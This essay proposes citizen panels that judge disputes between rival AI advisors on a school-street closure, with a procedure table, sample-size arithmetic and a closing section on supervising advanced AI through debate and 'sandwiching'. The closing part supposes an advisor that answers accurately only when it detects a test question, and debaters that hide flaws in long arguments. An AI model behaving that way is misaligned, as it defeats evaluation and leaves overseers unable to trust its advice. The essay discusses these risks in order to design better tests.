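Organisers of real assemblies have mostly used AI for tasks other than advising members on the question before them. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes LEXIMIN, an available algorithm for selecting members, and Pol.is, a system that Taiwan's government uses to combine large numbers of online opinions.

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, came closer. They built a tool that transcribed a discussion live and simulated comments from interested people who were absent, and used it in a 19-person student assembly on sustainability at a university campus. Participants and facilitators said the tool started new discussions and raised perspectives they had not considered. They also found some of its comments too general and worried about relying on AI to imagine other people's views. The study shows that citizens can use AI to find neglected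 points during an assembly, but it did not test whether those points were correct or improved the assembly's decisions.

*Beyond the Townhall* (2026) reports an experiment, based on a real planning project in Lausanne, that varied how people learned about the project before they talked to an AI system. The information they received affected what they remembered and how they then used the AI. An advisor that can answer any question may therefore not make up for a poor briefing, because people are unlikely to ask about a problem they don't know exists.

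### A design for one hearing

A city council could use a panel to decide whether to close the streets outside primary schools to cars at the start and end of the school day. Suppose one AI advisor says that closures in other cities cut child injuries by a fifth, and another says that the closures only moved the injuries to nearby streets. With the following procedure, 24 citizens could judge the dispute in about six days.

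| Step | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate facts, forecasts and values | Partly tested | Mazur's exercises with human scientists |
| 2. Choose 24 citizens by lottery | Tested | Oregon's panels had 18 to 24 members |
| 3. Each advisor submits ten claims with sources | Partly tested | AI debaters have cited sources, but without this limit |
| 4. Human experts check the sources | Untested with AI advisors | Oregon's neutral witnesses corrected campaigners |
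| 5. Jurors question both advisors | Partly tested | Individual judges have questioned AI debaters |
| 6. Jurors vote privately on the facts | Tested on a small scale | Votes combined in groups of three |
| 7. Jurors discuss the case and vote again | Partly tested | Short online chats did not improve accuracy |
| 8. Jurors write a report | Tested with human witnesses | Oregon's statements were mostly accurate |
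| 9. Officials reply in public | Tested | Irish governments undertake to respond |

"Tested" here means that someone has tried the step, not that it makes panels more accurate. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

The organisers first divide the question into three parts. Whether closures elsewhere reduced injuries is a matter of fact, whether they would do so in this city is a forecast, and how much inconvenience to impose on parents who drive is a question of values. When choosing the jurors, they ask volunteers for their opinion of closures as well as their age and district, so that the panel doesn't consist mainly of people who already agree.

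The two advisors come from different developers, and an independent firm tests the exact versions that will appear. Each advisor submits at most ten factual claims, which keeps the experts' work manageable. Even at two hours per claim, checking all 20 would take 40 hours. Both advisors can object to the experts before the hearing.

The experts check whether each source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it omits something important, but they don't say which advisor is right. Here they might report that the first advisor's main study covered 40 schools and did find that injuries fell by a fifth, but counted only injuries on the closed streets. The second advisor's study also counted injuries on the surrounding streets, but covered only one city.

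Jurors then question the advisors together. Everybody sees every answer, and the other advisor can reply. This is less convenient than private conversations, but no juror hears a claim that the opponent had no chance to dispute. The facilitator can ask saved copies of the advisors about ambiguous words. When an advisor makes a new factual claim, the experts check it before the vote.

For the first vote, each juror privately chooses the advisor that is more likely to be right about the injuries, states how confident they are and names the claim that mattered most. A checklist that directs jurors towards the evidence might help. In the detective experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those participants may already have been better judges, so the organisers would have to test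 whether the checklist improves jurors' verdicts.

Suppose the vote is 16 to 8 for the second advisor. If the jurors each had a 60% chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of the majority would be

(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁶⁻⁸ ≈ 26 to 1.

But the jurors all attended the same hearing, so the council should not use this figure. If earlier trials had shown that such panels are right 65% of the time, the odds would be less than 2 to 1.

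The jurors hold their discussion after this vote, mainly to consider the questions about values. If the discussion reveals a mistake about the facts, the experts check the point and the jurors vote on the facts again. The report gives both sets of votes, the claims that remain in doubt and the minority's reasons. The panel might recommend closing the streets at six schools for a year and counting injuries on the surrounding streets. Even jurors who disagree about the evidence could support that. The council then has 60 days to publish a reply to each finding and recommendation. *Lost in Translation* argues that policymakers often fail to listen when they ask citizens about AI. The required reply is meant to address this problem, though it would not make the panel more accurate.

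### A test with withheld answers

Organisers can find out how often such panels are right by giving them questions whose answers somebody already knows. The questions could come from researchers who have finished a study but not yet published it, or from statistics offices shortly before they release new figures. A third party holds the answers. The advisors work offline from a fixed library of documents, and their training must have ended before the answers became available.

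The organisers decide by lot which advisor defends the true answer and which speaks first, so that jurors can't succeed by favouring one company or one speaking position. In some hearings, the advisor defending the false answer should be one trained to win and free to choose its own claims. A test that used only cooperative advisors would miss the danger that Voudouris and colleagues describe. The organisers could also plant a few misleading citations to see whether the experts notice them.

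If a panel guesses, it will be right half of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an accuracy of 65% from guessing, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the organisers need

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5)]² ≈ 85

independent verdicts. With a new panel of 24 for each verdict, that is 2,040 people. The panels also need many different questions, because 85 verdicts on one question would mostly show whether that question was easy.

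Giving each panel five questions would cost less, but verdicts from the same panel may be wrong for the same reasons. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the organisers would need 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many verdicts, or 119. That would take 24 panels, or 576 people. They could run a first version online, with shorter hearings, and hold full hearings only if it went well.

Beating a coin is also a low standard. Suppose that, in past disputes between the two advisors, the first was right 70% of the time and the second 30%. If a panel with an accuracy of 65% sides with the second advisor, the odds that the second is right are

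(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.8 to 1,

or about 44%. An official should still follow the first advisor. The verdict would be useful as a warning, but only a panel that was right more than 70% of the time should overrule that record. The test should therefore compare panels with a single official, and with a simple rule of trusting the advisor that has been more reliable. These comparisons need more data. To distinguish 65% from 75%, for example, the organisers would need about 330 independent verdicts from each procedure.

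### Questions that no human can check

A test like this can include only questions that people can already answer. Researchers who study the supervision of advanced AI call the arrangement "sandwiching", because the AI system stands between a non-expert who judges it and an expert who knows the answer. There may be no such expert for some future advice. An AI system might recommend an economic policy based on a model too complicated for any economist to understand. People checking its sources could then confirm every citation without being able to tell whether the conclusion follows.

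The gap in ability between panels and advisors may itself affect how well panels judge. Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments with AI judges in which debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. In their own experiments, debate helped human judges despite a presumably large gap, but the questions were simple. Organisers could group the withheld questions by difficulty to see whether accuracy falls on harder ones. If panels were right 75% of the time on easy questions, 65% on harder ones and 55% on the hardest, nobody should trust them with questions beyond that range. A steady 65% would be more encouraging, but it would not show how panels would do when even the experts could not follow the argument.

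A dishonest advisor could also pass the test by answering accurately only when it can tell that a question has a known answer. Organisers can make this harder by making test questions look like real ones, but a capable advisor may notice differences that they overlooked.

An honest opponent may not be enough to protect the panel either. In the early experiments with human debaters, ambiguous language was one problem and long arguments with a well-hidden flaw were another. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the bad step, so jurors would see only a detailed case and a vague objection. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, a procedure that avoids this problem in theory under certain conditions. UK AISI's agenda lists a trial with human participants among the experiments that researchers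 still need to run.
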